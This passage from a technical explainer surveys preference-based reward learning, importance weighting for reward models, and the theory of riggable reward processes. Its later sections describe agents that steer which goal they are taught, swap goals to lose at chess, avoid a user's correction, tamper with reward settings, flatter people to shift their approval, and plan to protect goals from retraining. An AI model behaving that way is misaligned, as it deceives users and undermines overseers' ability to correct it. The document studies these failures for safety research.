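The learner can also gather its examples before it has any reward estimate, so that an early underestimate cannot affect which examples it collects. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) proposes this for an agent that acts over several steps. The agent first explores its environment without feedback and collects trajectories (sequences of situations and actions) chosen so that comparisons among them will reveal the reward. People then compare the trajectories, and the agent fits the reward to those comparisons and works out a policy.

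A single round of feedback on the starting policy's responses has that property too, but the responses are only as varied as the policy happens to make them. Reward-agnostic exploration varies them deliberately. For example, suppose the reward is a weighted sum of 20 features, such as whether an answer is concise or includes a warning. There are about a million combinations of features but only 20 weights to learn, so comparisons that vary every feature can identify the best combination even if it never appears in any of them.

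Zhan and colleagues prove that their method finds a near-optimal policy with less human feedback than earlier theory required. They assume the reward is linear in known features, and their results cover environments with a similarly simple structure. The agent does not need to know how its environment responds to its actions.

Chatbots fit those assumptions badly. Liu and colleagues note that a 7-billion-parameter Llama model represents each answer with 4,096 numbers, which could serve as features, but human preferences may not be linear in them. Because the behaviour is deliberately varied, people also cast many votes on poor behaviour that a learner with even a rough reward estimate would have skipped. The approach suits agents that can explore easily in simulation, where human judgement is the main expense.

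### When a bad response harms someone

The guarantees for XPO, SE-POPO and greedy sampling all treat a bad response as a limited loss of reward. XPO's theorem covers only the final policy, so it does not separately limit how bad any one response may be during training. An optimistic bonus provides no way to distinguish an excellent rare answer from a dangerous one before someone judges it, and some answers may be rare from a safety-trained chatbot because earlier training discouraged them. Comparisons make this harder to correct because one response wins even when both are harmful.

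Whether a trial is worthwhile depends on who sees the answer first. Suppose an untried kind of answer has a 25% chance of being better, in which case it would earn an extra 0.1 approvals per use over 1,000 later uses. Trying it is worth about 25 approvals. If it also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a harm that the developers would give up 100,000 approvals to prevent, the expected loss is 100 approvals, and they should not try it on a user. If a paid judge reads the answer first and this makes the harm ten times less likely, the expected loss falls to 10 approvals and the trial is worthwhile. This check helps less with an agent that can delete files or send money, unless the judge sees the proposed action before the agent carries it out.

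## How can a learner correct for having collected its own data?

Exploration improves the data a learner has yet to collect. To correct for selection in the data it already has, developers can give more weight to comparisons the learner was unlikely to choose. This weighting works well for measuring how often a reward model is wrong. It is less dependable for training a better one, and it cannot make up for behaviour missing from the data.

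### Weighting each comparison

Suppose developers want a reward model's average loss over a distribution of comparisons p, but their labelled comparisons came from another distribution q. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) gives

average loss under p = Σ p(x) × loss(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × loss(x)

The last expression is an average over q, so the developers can estimate it from the comparisons they have, multiplying each loss by the importance weight, p(x)/q(x). The identity holds only if q(x) is above zero wherever p(x) is.

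For example, take a pool of 100 comparisons, of which 20 are hard and 80 are easy. A reward model predicts the wrong winner in 40% of the hard ones and 5% of the easy ones, so its true error rate is 12%. An acquisition rule that looks for uncertainty labels 16 hard comparisons and 4 easy ones. The expected error rate in that sample is

(16 × 0.40 + 4 × 0.05) / 20 = 33%

Hard comparisons make up 20% of the pool but 80% of the sample, so each gets a weight of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Each easy one gets 0.8/0.2, or 4. The weighted estimate is

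(16 × 0.25 × 0.40 + 4 × 4 × 0.05) / 20 = 12%

The weighted estimate is right on average, but noisy. A single error among the four easy comparisons adds 20 percentage points to it. If errors are independent, its standard deviation is about 9 points, compared with 7 for twenty comparisons chosen at random. A rule that selected seven hard comparisons and thirteen easy ones would reduce the standard deviation to about 6. Weighting can remove the bias from both samples, but only the second gives a less noisy estimate than random selection.

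### When removing the bias makes the model worse

Acquisition rules usually pick from a pool without putting anything back, so the selection probabilities change after every pick. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, show that ordinary importance weights then give a biased answer. Their first remedy, called PURE, makes a new estimate of the pool's average loss after each pick m:

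estimate = (loss on the new pick) / (N × q_m) + (sum of losses on earlier picks) / N

N is the pool size, and q_m is the rule's probability of making that pick. The learner already has the losses on its earlier picks, so the new pick only has to represent the comparisons that were still unlabelled. PURE averages these estimates over all M picks.

However, PURE counts early picks more heavily than late ones, even if the rule picks at random. The second estimator, LURE, averages the same estimates in different proportions to remove this imbalance. Its weight for pick m is

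v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1) × q_m) − 1]

In the example, suppose the rule gives each hard comparison a 4% chance of being picked first and each easy one a 0.25% chance. With 20 picks planned, LURE gives the first pick a weight of 0.39 if it is hard and 3.42 if it is easy. These are closer to 1 than the ordinary importance weights of 0.25 and 4 because the learner will label a fifth of the pool. If it labelled the whole pool, every weight would be 1.

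Both estimators need every unlabelled comparison to have some chance of selection. A rule that always takes the highest-ranked comparison fails this condition, but Farquhar and colleagues suggest the simple fix of picking at random with a small probability ε. If the rule in the example never picked the easy comparisons, the expected estimate would be 8%, because it would miss the 4 percentage points that come from them.

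The team then trained models with the corrected weights. This produced a better linear regression model, but it usually made small neural networks for image classification slightly worse, even though the weights removed the bias and often reduced the noise in the loss estimate.

Farquhar and colleagues explain this by a second bias, overfitting, which makes a trained network's measured loss too low. Active selection favours hard examples, which makes the measured loss too high. In their networks the two errors partly cancelled, so correcting only one removed the offset. A straight line has little capacity to overfit, so it had little opposing error to lose.

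"On Statistical Bias in Active Learning" recommends LURE for measuring the loss of a finished model, where overfitting to the labelled examples is no longer a concern. In training, LURE is more likely to help when the model is too simple to fit the data perfectly. This is consistent with the Bayesian result that the learner's choices cancel, because that result assumes the model is correct, and a simple model is often wrong.

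Importance weights can also lose their effect during training. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that they influenced deep networks early on, but that the influence faded if the network could separate its training examples perfectly. Such a network can fit every label without trading accuracy on one example for accuracy on another, so weighting some examples more heavily makes little difference. Penalising large network weights restored some of the effect. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later explained the fading mathematically. A reward model large enough to memorise its comparisons could lose the benefit of importance weights in the same way.

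### Reweighting old comparisons for a new policy

The same idea can make old comparisons stand in for ones between the current policy's responses. Ackermann and colleagues, whose 2025 work showed why the best-fitting reward model depends on the policy, weight each old comparison by

w = [π_new(winner) × π_new(loser)] / [π_old(winner) × π_old(loser)]

where π_new and π_old are the probabilities that the current policy and the original one give to a response. The chance that people prefer the winner would appear above and below the line, so it cancels.

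In the earlier three-length example where the original policy writes three paragraphs only 1% of the time, suppose the new policy writes two or three equally often. Comparisons that include a one-paragraph answer get a weight of zero, and those between two and three paragraphs get a weight of about 50. With unlimited data, the fitted slope is then −1, which is correct for the new policy, whereas it was about 0.9 without weights. But in a dataset of 1,000 old comparisons, only about ten are between two and three paragraphs, so the new slope would depend on about ten votes.

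The weights for real text are far more extreme, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the new policy makes every token of two 50-token summaries 10% more probable, the weight for the pair is 1.1^100, or about 14,000. Ackermann and colleagues prove an upper bound on the weighted reward model's excess loss, and this bound grows in proportion to the largest possible weight. If that weight grows tenfold, a developer would typically need a hundred times as many comparisons to keep the bound the same. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models*, a 2025 work on learning from logged feedback, describes the same danger in training a policy directly on weighted data, where the variance can be unbounded and the resulting policy very poor.

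Ackermann and colleagues therefore flatten the weights by raising them to a small power. A power of 1 gives the full correction and a power of 0 gives none. They call the whole procedure off-policy corrected reward modelling, and each stage has three steps:

1. Fit a reward model to the original comparisons, with equal weights in the first stage and flattened importance weights after that.
2. Train the policy on 100,000 of its own responses, with a KL penalty for moving away from the policy at the start of the stage.
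3. Before the next stage, reset the optimiser and the value network, which predicts how much reward the policy will get.

The procedure needs no new human judgements. The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model both to produce the original labels and to measure how often the trained policy's answers beat reference answers.

| Policy and task | Standard training | Two stages | Three stages |
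|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, chatbot | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chatbot | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three runs and the others come from one run each. The gains were much larger for summaries than for chatbots. When GPT-4.1 nano labelled and judged the summaries instead, the win rate for Pythia 1B rose from 57.0% to 70.4% over three stages. Three stages took modestly more computing time than standard training (653 minutes against 549).

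### Where the improvement came from

It is doubtful that the importance weights caused most of this improvement. The language-model experiments in the table used a power of 0.001. If the new policy is e^50 times more likely than the old one to write a given pair, the full weight is about 5 × 10²¹, but the flattened weight is

(e^50)^0.001 = e^0.05 ≈ 1.05

Before flattening the ratio, those experiments also limited it by dividing by a mixture of the two policies' probabilities instead of the old policy's alone. This caps the ratio at 10 and the flattened weight at about 1.002. A pair that the new policy is e^50 times less likely to write than the old policy still gets a weight of about 0.95, so the comparisons counted almost equally. The proof that weighting finds the right reward model does not apply to weights this flat.

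Ackermann and colleagues defend the small power on the grounds that it roughly averages the ratios for individual tokens. A true geometric average for a pair of 106-token responses would need a power of about 0.005. They also tried powers from 0.001 to 0.03 without the cap, and two-stage win rates ranged from 70.0% to 74.3% with no clear trend, although a power of 0.03 turns the ratio of e^50 into a weight of 4.5.

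Their procedure also changes the reference point of the KL penalty, which is normally the starting policy. To separate the effects, they ran variants of the summarization training with Pythia 1B, using one random seed.

| Variant | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 59.6% |
| Standard training with the value network and optimiser reset | 60.0% |
| Standard training with the KL reference moved to the latest policy | 67.5% |
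| Full procedure, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full procedure, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model gave 7.9 of the 12.1 points that the full procedure gained over three stages. The remaining 4.2 points could come from the weights or just from fitting a new reward model. A second model fitted to the same comparisons may make different random errors, and the policy would then lose some of the score it got by exploiting the first model's errors. A 4.2-point gap is also small for a single run, since win rates in the three-run experiment had standard deviations of 2 to 3 points.

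Later work makes the KL reference look even more important. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) moved the reference repeatedly, without importance weights or a new reward model. On the same summary task, judged by the same gold model, the win rate for Pythia 1B rose from 62.2% to 78.1%. The paper used a different reinforcement-learning algorithm, so the result does not show that moving the reference works better than the full 2025 procedure.

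No fixed penalty the researchers tried matched the moving reference, although in theory the best policy after i stages is the one that a single penalty 1/i as strong would produce. They argue that long training after each move leads the policy to flat regions, where small changes to its parameters barely reduce its score. In their measurements for Pythia 1B, the reward model became more accurate about the policy's responses as this happened.

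For Qwen 2.5 1.5B, however, moving the reference alone left the win rate almost unchanged, at 82.0% against 82.5%, whereas the full 2025 procedure had raised it from 80.5% to 89.6%. Refitting the reward model may therefore matter for some policies. The 2025 experiments did not include a direct test, which would repeat the full procedure with every importance weight set to 1. The best evidence for the weights themselves is still the toy experiment with pairs of numbers, where unflattened weights helped the policy get close to the optimum in three stages.

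### Adapting the reward model to unlabelled responses

Importance weighting needs the original policy's probabilities, which developers may not have. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) proposes DIAL, which needs only the old labelled comparisons and some unlabelled responses from the new policy.

DIAL trains a language model with two small output networks. One predicts rewards and is trained on the old comparisons in the usual way. The other, called the critic, detects differences between the language model's internal representations of old and new responses. Training then adjusts the language model to reduce these differences while keeping its reward predictions accurate on the old comparisons. If this succeeds, the features that distinguish good answers from bad in the old data should also distinguish them in the new data.

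The critic estimates the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike an importance weight, this distance is meaningful even when the two sets of responses have nothing in common. Wu and Choudhury give the bound

error on new responses ≤ error on old responses + K × W / 2

where W is the Wasserstein distance and K limits how fast the predicted reward can change from one response to another. Such a bound can be useful only if people's preferences follow the same pattern in both sets.

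DIAL can go wrong when the old comparisons are between answers of one and two paragraphs and the new policy writes answers of two or three. It could make the two sets look alike by matching one paragraph with two and two with three, and the reward model would then wrongly favour three paragraphs. It could also correctly match one paragraph with three and leave two as it is, but unlabelled answers are not enough to determine which match is correct. Wu and Choudhury similarly warn that the model may find a shortcut that aligns the two sets without transferring what people care about.

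DIAL was tested during policy training on questions that sounded potentially harmful, where the chatbot had to decide whether to answer or refuse. After each pass of training, DIAL adapted the reward model to responses sampled from the latest policy. Over three runs, the policy improved faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on separate test questions. The test used a single dataset with a clear right answer to each question. DIAL's other results, such as an increase in accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1% when transferring preferences from English to other languages, do not involve a changing policy.

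*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) feeds the policy's internal states into the reward model so that the reward model's scores can adjust as the policy changes.

Some developers have a reward model but none of the data behind it. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, leave such a model unchanged and reduce the influence of its less reliable scores. For each prompt, the policy writes several responses, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The method calculates how far the reward model's last layer would have to change to move a response to the other side of the average:

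margin = |score − group average| / distance of the response's features from the group's average features

The training update for that response then gets a weight of 1 − ε/margin, where a larger ε means more caution. Suppose two responses both score 1 above average, but one has features at a distance of 2 from the average and the other at 10. Their margins are 0.5 and 0.1, so with ε at 0.05 their weights are 0.9 and 0.5. In tests with a gold reward model, this weighting gave the highest win rate in most settings. However, the method still uses the reward model to find that model's own weak points. If the reward is linear in a single feature, every response has the same margin, so the method could not single out the three-paragraph answers.

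### Records, audits and split samples

Developers can correct for the learner's choice of data much more easily later if they record selection probabilities when the learner makes that choice. For comparisons drawn from a pool, the record should include the candidates and the probability that the acquisition rule gave each one. For responses sampled from a policy, it should include the policy version, the sampling settings and the probability of each response.

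WPO, a variant of DPO, weights each comparison by the new policy's probabilities and leaves out the old policy's. Ackermann and colleagues point out that this adjustment is correct only if the old policy was equally likely to write every response. In their tests, WPO beat ordinary DPO in three of six settings and lost in the other three.

A random audit sample avoids the need for weights. The developers randomly sample the current policy's responses and ask people to compare them, but don't use the results to train the reward model or to pick further questions. The audit shows whether the reward model is calibrated for that policy. Suppose that in each of 200 audited pairs, the reward model gives one response a 73% chance of winning, but people choose that response in only 60% of the pairs. The gap is about four standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A gap of 3 points would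 be inconclusive because it is only about one standard error.

Developers have to repeat the audit as the policy changes. In the example of the three lengths, an audit of the first policy's answers would have found the slope of 1 perfectly calibrated, just before training moved the policy to answers where that slope was wrong. If developers use one audit to choose among many reward models, the winner's curse applies, and they will need fresh comparisons to measure the chosen model fairly.

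Splitting the sample prevents the double counting described earlier. The learner with ten votes, six of them approvals, could split them into two sets of five, each with three approvals. Updating a uniform prior on the first set gives Beta(4,3), and updating that on the second gives Beta(7,5), which counts each vote once.

When developers set the prior by a cruder method, such as looking at raw averages, how they split the data matters, because the number of votes on an option in one part may depend on how the option did in the other. Fitting the prior to the earlier votes and updating on the later ones is safer, because the earlier results affect which questions come next but not how an unbiased judge answers them. The drawback is that each part has fewer votes. Zhao and Jun's algorithm has a similar drawback because it collects new votes for its final reward model.

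### What weighting cannot recover

All these weights multiply existing votes, so a type of behaviour with no votes stays at zero whatever its weight. Language models give every possible response some probability, so any behaviour could in principle receive votes. Ackermann and colleagues rely on this fact in their derivation, but the probability can be too small to help in practice. At a KL divergence of 50 nats, the old policy would write a typical response from the new policy about once in 5 × 10²¹ attempts, and Ackermann and colleagues' dataset had about 278,000 pairs. Some responses can also have zero probability if the developers sample each token only from the policy's top few choices, as Asghari and colleagues did.

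An unbiased estimate can be of little use, as the chatbot that had almost stopped giving concise answers shows. It wrote one concise answer per 10,000 responses on average, and a batch contained 2,000 responses. Suppose the developers reweight this batch to represent a policy that writes concise answers half the time. Each concise answer gets a weight of 5,000. In 82% of batches, the chatbot writes no concise answers, so their weighted share is 0%. In most of the others it writes exactly one, and the weighted share is 250%. The average over all batches is the correct 50%, but no single batch gives a usable estimate. The developers have to make the policy write more concise answers and ask people to judge them.

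Weighting also cannot correct judgements that the agent has influenced. The chance that people prefer the winner cancels from the weight formula only if people would judge the pair the same way under both policies. Suppose people used to prefer a candid answer to a flattering one 70% of the time, but after months with a flattering chatbot they do so only 40% of the time. Any weights based on the responses alone would still give the candid answer an expected win rate of 40%, and so would a random audit, because the same people judge it.

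## Can an agent influence which goal it is taught?

A chatbot that flatters people for months may change which answers they prefer without gaining anything by it. But an agent that maximises a reward it will later learn from the same people has an incentive to influence them, because it can steer them towards teaching it a reward that is easy to earn.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, worked out when an agent has an incentive to influence which goal it is taught. Their agent learns its reward function and acts on it at the same time, within a single lifetime. In one example, an algorithm asks a user for a secret password and earns reward, indirectly, when the user types it correctly, so it gains by telling the user the password.

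### A reward that depends on the agent's history

A history h is the complete record of what the agent did and observed. In this theory, a reward-learning process is a rule that assigns a probability P(R | h) to each candidate reward function R once the history is complete. The reward function then scores that same history, so the value of a policy is

value = Σ P(h | policy) × [Σ P(R | h) × R(h)]

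The outer sum is over histories, and the inner sum is over reward functions. The agent's actions affect both which history occurs and which reward function is used to score it. The agent can therefore raise the value by doing well at its goal or by ending up with an easier goal.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child deciding whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and adopts the answer as its goal. Banking is easier to do well at, so the banker goal is worth 10 and the doctor goal 1. Whether the child can exploit this difference depends on what it believes about its parents.

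### Three beliefs about the same parents

Suppose the child believes that its parents agree, and that they are equally likely to favour either career. Then there is a fact about which career is right, and asking either parent reveals it. This process is uninfluenceable, because the reward depends only on the environment (here, on what the parents think). Formally, there must be a rule P(R | environment) such that

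P(R | h) = Σ P(R | environment) × P(environment | h)

where the sum runs over possible environments. The history matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in.

If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father will say "doctor", it can choose its own goal by choosing whom to ask. It asks its mother because that leads to a reward of 10 instead of 1. A learning process is unriggable if the average of the candidate reward functions, each weighted by how likely the agent is to end up with it under a given policy, is the same for every policy, from every point in the agent's life. The child's process is riggable because the average is the banker reward if it asks its mother and the doctor reward if it asks its father.

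Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, for the same reason that a Bayesian learner with a sound model cannot pick questions that it expects to raise its estimate of an option.

An unriggable process can still be influenceable. Suppose each parent's answer is an independent coin toss. The child has an even chance of either goal whichever parent it asks, so the process is unriggable. But no fact about the environment determines the goal. When the mother says "banker", the child adopts the banker goal for certain, although it doesn't know what its father would have said. For the process to be uninfluenceable, banker would have to be the right goal even in the world where the father says "doctor". But if the child had asked its father in that same world, doctor would have to be the right goal, which is a contradiction.

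The child follows the same rule in all three cases, and only its beliefs differ. So a process that is uninfluenceable according to the agent's beliefs can still go wrong if those beliefs are false. A child who wrongly believes its parents agree has no incentive to favour one of them, but its choice of parent still decides its career.

### Losing at chess on purpose

An agent can exploit even an unriggable process. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black in chess, and its goal is normally for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins.

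The agent is equally likely to be rewarded for a white win or a black win whether or not it swaps the goals, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so an agent that would earn 0.5 on average against an equal opponent could earn nearly 1 by swapping the goals. The test for riggability doesn't detect this because it averages over the goals and doesn't account for which side the agent plays when it gets each one.

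Armstrong and colleagues also prove that, if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function after every history. The two processes have the same optimal behaviour, so the chess agent would still swap the goals and lose on purpose. The counterpart may also use odd goals. For the parents who answer by coin toss, it assigns the child a goal of 1.5 times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward in the world where both say "banker". An uninfluenceable process bases the goal on facts about the environment, but those may not be the facts its designers had in mind.

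### Worse off under every goal

A riggable process can lead an agent to do something that is worse under every goal it might have. Suppose the child who knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor" now loses 1 point under either goal if it asks its mother.

| | Score under the banker goal | Score under the doctor goal |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

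Asking the father scores 1 point more than asking the mother, whichever goal is right. But the child learns the banker goal if it asks its mother and the doctor goal if it asks its father. It therefore compares 9 points for asking its mother with 1 point for asking its father, and asks its mother.

Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never does it, and that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would make the best policy do it. A relabelling replaces each candidate reward function with another, so that an average of several functions becomes the same average of their replacements.

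The theorem depends on relabelling the goals, so a riggable process need not cause this loss with the goals it actually has. Without the 1-point penalty, asking the mother is no worse than asking the father under either goal, yet the process is just as riggable. The theorem therefore shows a fault in how the process turns feedback into goals, which could cause the loss if the goals were different.

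Observing the agent may not reveal the fault either. The inner sum in the value formula gives each history a single score, so an agent whose one fixed goal was that score would behave identically. Developers therefore have to look for riggability in the design of the learning process.

### Pointless questions and refusals to ask

Armstrong and colleagues tested the theory in a gridworld, a simulated grid four squares wide and three high. The money is one square north of the agent's starting point and a stethoscope is one square south. The father is one square west and the mother two squares east. Reaching the money earns a reward of 10 under the banker goal, and reaching the stethoscope earns 1 under the doctor goal. Each turn subtracts 0.1 under both goals.

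The first parent the agent visits determines its goal. If it visits neither, each goal counts for half. The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct and compared this standard agent with a counterfactual one, whose goal is whatever the mother would say if asked. They trained each agent 1,000 times with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. The table lists the value of the best policy for each agent. The nominal score uses the goal the agent ends up with, and the true score uses the mother's answer.

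| Parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Nominal score | True score | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Two independent coin tosses | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same, either career equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

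In the first case, the agent spends five turns asking a question whose answer is already certain. It cannot skip the question, because the banker goal counts fully only once the mother's answer is in its history. The agent would score 0.4 more under either goal if it went straight to the money, so it sacrifices reward with certainty.

When both parents would say "doctor", the agent goes to the money without asking either of them. Until it asks, the banker goal keeps a weight of one half, so reaching the money is nominally worth 4.9 (half of 10, minus 0.1 for the turn). Asking the nearer parent would settle the goal as doctor, and the agent could then score at most 0.7. Under the true goal, doctor, the money is the wrong square, and going there earns −0.1.

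With the coin tosses, the agent asks its father because the round trip takes three turns instead of five. It then scores 9.7 or 0.7, an average of 5.2. But half the time the mother would have given the other answer and the agent's true score is −0.3, which brings the average down to 2.45. The agent saves two turns by consulting the wrong person, but it isn't steering towards the easier goal, because the process in this case is unriggable.

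These experiments show that an ordinary learning algorithm can find the behaviour the theory predicts, at least in a world of twelve squares. They do not show how likely a chatbot is to find anything similar.

### Learning what a default policy would have revealed

The counterfactual agent avoids all three failures because nothing it does can change its goal. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a reward written on a note in an envelope. An agent that has to maximise whatever reward somebody puts in the envelope an hour from now can write the note itself. If it instead has to maximise the reward that somebody *would have written* had nobody switched it on, it can still write a note, but doing so provides no information about what that person would have written.

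The method works for any reward-learning process. Designers choose a fixed default policy and define

P(R | environment) = Σ P(h | default policy, environment) × P(R | h)

The new process is uninfluenceable because what the agent would be taught under the default policy depends only on the environment. In the gridworld, the default policy is to walk east three times, which takes the agent to its mother. The agent doesn't have to follow this policy. When it already knows what she would say, it goes straight to the right square.

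The protection depends on choices designers must make in advance. In the gridworld, the mother's answer counted as correct only because the default policy led to her. With "walk west" as the default, the father's answer would have counted as correct. The method offers no way to tell which parent gives better advice. Designers also have to define what counts as asking and what counts as a parent, which is much harder outside a gridworld. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. Making the process uninfluenceable may therefore mean giving up the chance to fix it later.

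Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) point out a related drawback in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. The agent may ignore a real correction if people would not have made it under the default policy. Suppose a household robot's default is to stand still, but it starts waking the baby while it works. The parents' complaint may not count, because they would have had no reason to complain if the robot had stood still.

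Armstrong and colleagues also describe an algebraic remedy, which adjusts the goals until the expected reward function no longer depends on the policy. This can produce goals that nobody proposed. Suppose the default action gives the child the banker goal, while another action chooses between banker and doctor by coin flip. If the coin lands on "banker", the adjusted goal is 1.5 times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward. If it lands on "doctor", the adjusted goal is an equal mixture of the two. The average is the banker reward, as required, but a child whose coin landed on "banker" would be penalised for success as a doctor.

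### Causal paths from actions to rewards

Everitt and colleagues study the same incentive with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can gain reward by changing something only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that thing, to its reward. The absence of such a chain therefore rules out the incentive, but its presence shows only that the incentive may exist.

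In one example, an agent should gather diamonds, but its reward program mistakenly favours rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the program. The agent can also step on squares that change the program's settings. Its behaviour depends on how it plans.

| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| It maximises the reward that the program will give in future | Changes the settings to reward both, then gathers rocks and diamonds |
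| It judges the future by today's program, but expects later programs to guide its later actions | Avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| It judges the future by today's program and plans as if that program will guide all its later actions | Passes the user, accepts the correction and gathers diamonds |

An agent that judges the future by its current reward program has no incentive to switch to one that is easier to satisfy. But if it also anticipates that a correction would change its later behaviour, it gains by preventing the correction. If it ignores this effect, it has no reason to resist or seek the correction.

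The result for the last agent assumes that the reward program affects the world only through the agent's actions and that the reward depends only on the state of the world. The first assumption fails if other people can read the program, because the agent might then gain by changing it to look more cooperative.

A developer might build one of these agents unintentionally. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning may naturally ignore changes to the reward program, while some variants of SARSA, a closely related algorithm, may take them into account.

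### When ordinary training creates the incentive

Training a chatbot usually gives it a much weaker incentive than the one in Armstrong and colleagues' theory. The reward model is frozen within each round, so the score it gives a response does not include any effect the response has on how people vote in later rounds. In this respect, training resembles the last agent in the table, which judges everything by today's reward. Everitt and colleagues modelled agents that learn during deployment. They expected many of their results to carry over in some form to agents that gather data and learn in separate phases, but left the details to later work.

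A frozen reward model can still favour manipulation within a single response. If an answer wins votes by flattering people, a reward model trained on those votes can learn to score flattery highly, as may happen when language models are trained on user ratings. The answer does not need to influence later rounds, only the vote on itself.

Repeated rounds can restore the stronger incentive if the agent earns reward for effects that last from one round to the next. Suppose people approve of 70% of candid answers and 60% of flattering ones, but after a round of flattery they get used to it and approve of 90% of flattering answers. A reward model fitted to the first round of votes scores candid answers higher, so training on it alone would not lead the chatbot to flatter. But over two rounds with one question each, a candid chatbot earns an average of 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 approvals, and a flattering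 one earns 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5. An agent trained to maximise total approval over both rounds would therefore gain by flattering people in the first.

Developers could create the same pressure without changing the training objective. Suppose they ran several versions of the chatbot through both rounds, each with its own users, and kept the one with the highest approval at the end. They would choose a flattering version with 90% approval over a candid one with 70%. This selection would reward the change in people's standards even if no single training update did.

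The policy might also learn to plan across rounds. If it had a goal that lasted beyond the current task and could predict that votes on its behaviour would shape its later training, it could gain by behaving in ways that protected that goal, like the agent that avoids the user. Training against a frozen reward model doesn't directly reward such planning, but it doesn't rule it out.

The incentive appears when training or selection gives credit across updates, which can happen as easily with monthly rounds as with continuous learning. Updating the reward model more often does not by itself create the incentive, because a response scored only by the latest reward model gets no credit for its effect on later votes.

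### Agents that are uncertain about a fixed goal

The child in Armstrong and colleagues' example has no right career until a parent names one. One response is to design agents whose goal is already settled but which they have yet to learn. Assistance games do this by having a person and an AI assistant share a reward function that only the person knows. In the dissertation *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, Shah uses this model to combine several sources of evidence about what a person wants. Hadfield-Menell (2021) argues in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* that uncertainty about the goal gives an agent an incentive to seek human supervision.

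Everitt and colleagues call this approach direct learning. The person's true goal is fixed in the model, so the agent cannot get an easier one by changing the feedback. They show that, under conditions like the earlier ones, the agent can gain by influencing the feedback only if this makes the feedback more informative about the true goal. In the gridworld, an assistant that knew the mother would say "doctor", and that she was right, would go straight to the stethoscope.

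But an uncertain assistant has a reason to ask only if the answer is worth the time it takes to get. Suppose the mother is always right and the assistant thinks either career is equally likely. Asking her takes five turns and earns 5.0 on average, while going straight for the money earns 4.9. If she were one square further away, asking would earn only 4.8, so the assistant would go straight for the money. This refusal differs from the earlier one because the assistant isn't protecting an easier goal.

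The assistant may also ask and then disregard the answer. Suppose the father is right 75% of the time and says "doctor". Before subtracting the penalty for turns taken, going for the stethoscope would earn an average reward of 0.75, and going for the money would earn 2.5. The assistant would choose the stethoscope only if it were more than 91% sure of "doctor". The threshold is that high because the designers made one goal worth ten times as much as the other.

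Assistance games therefore depend heavily on the assistant's assumptions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a 2026 paper on these games, makes the usual assumptions that the person knows her goal and that both players know the prior over goals. It also notes that what an action reveals depends on the person's whole policy. For example, a nod is weaker evidence of agreement if the person also nods to be polite.

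Everitt and colleagues explain that the assistant never observes the true reward, so it can't learn from its own data alone how feedback depends on that reward. Designers have to specify this relationship. If they get it wrong, the assistant may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative or treat feedback it has corrupted as honest. Even if they specify it correctly, the assistant's incentive to learn more could lead to harmful behaviour, such as forcing people to answer questions.

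People who are still discovering what they like pose a particular difficulty. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulated people with four imperfect ways of learning which options were best. A robot that correctly modeled how they learned helped in all four cases, but one that assumed they already knew what was best, apart from occasional mistakes, could leave them worse off than they would have been without help.

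Early tests of assistance games were also very small. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, note that earlier work typically had about ten or fewer possible goals, while their environment has about 10^400. They propose assistance games as an alternative to RLHF and argue that these games remove its incentives for deception. That argument applies to an assistant that plans as the game prescribes. A neural network trained in some other way may not reason about an unknown goal at all, even if its designers describe its task as an assistance game.

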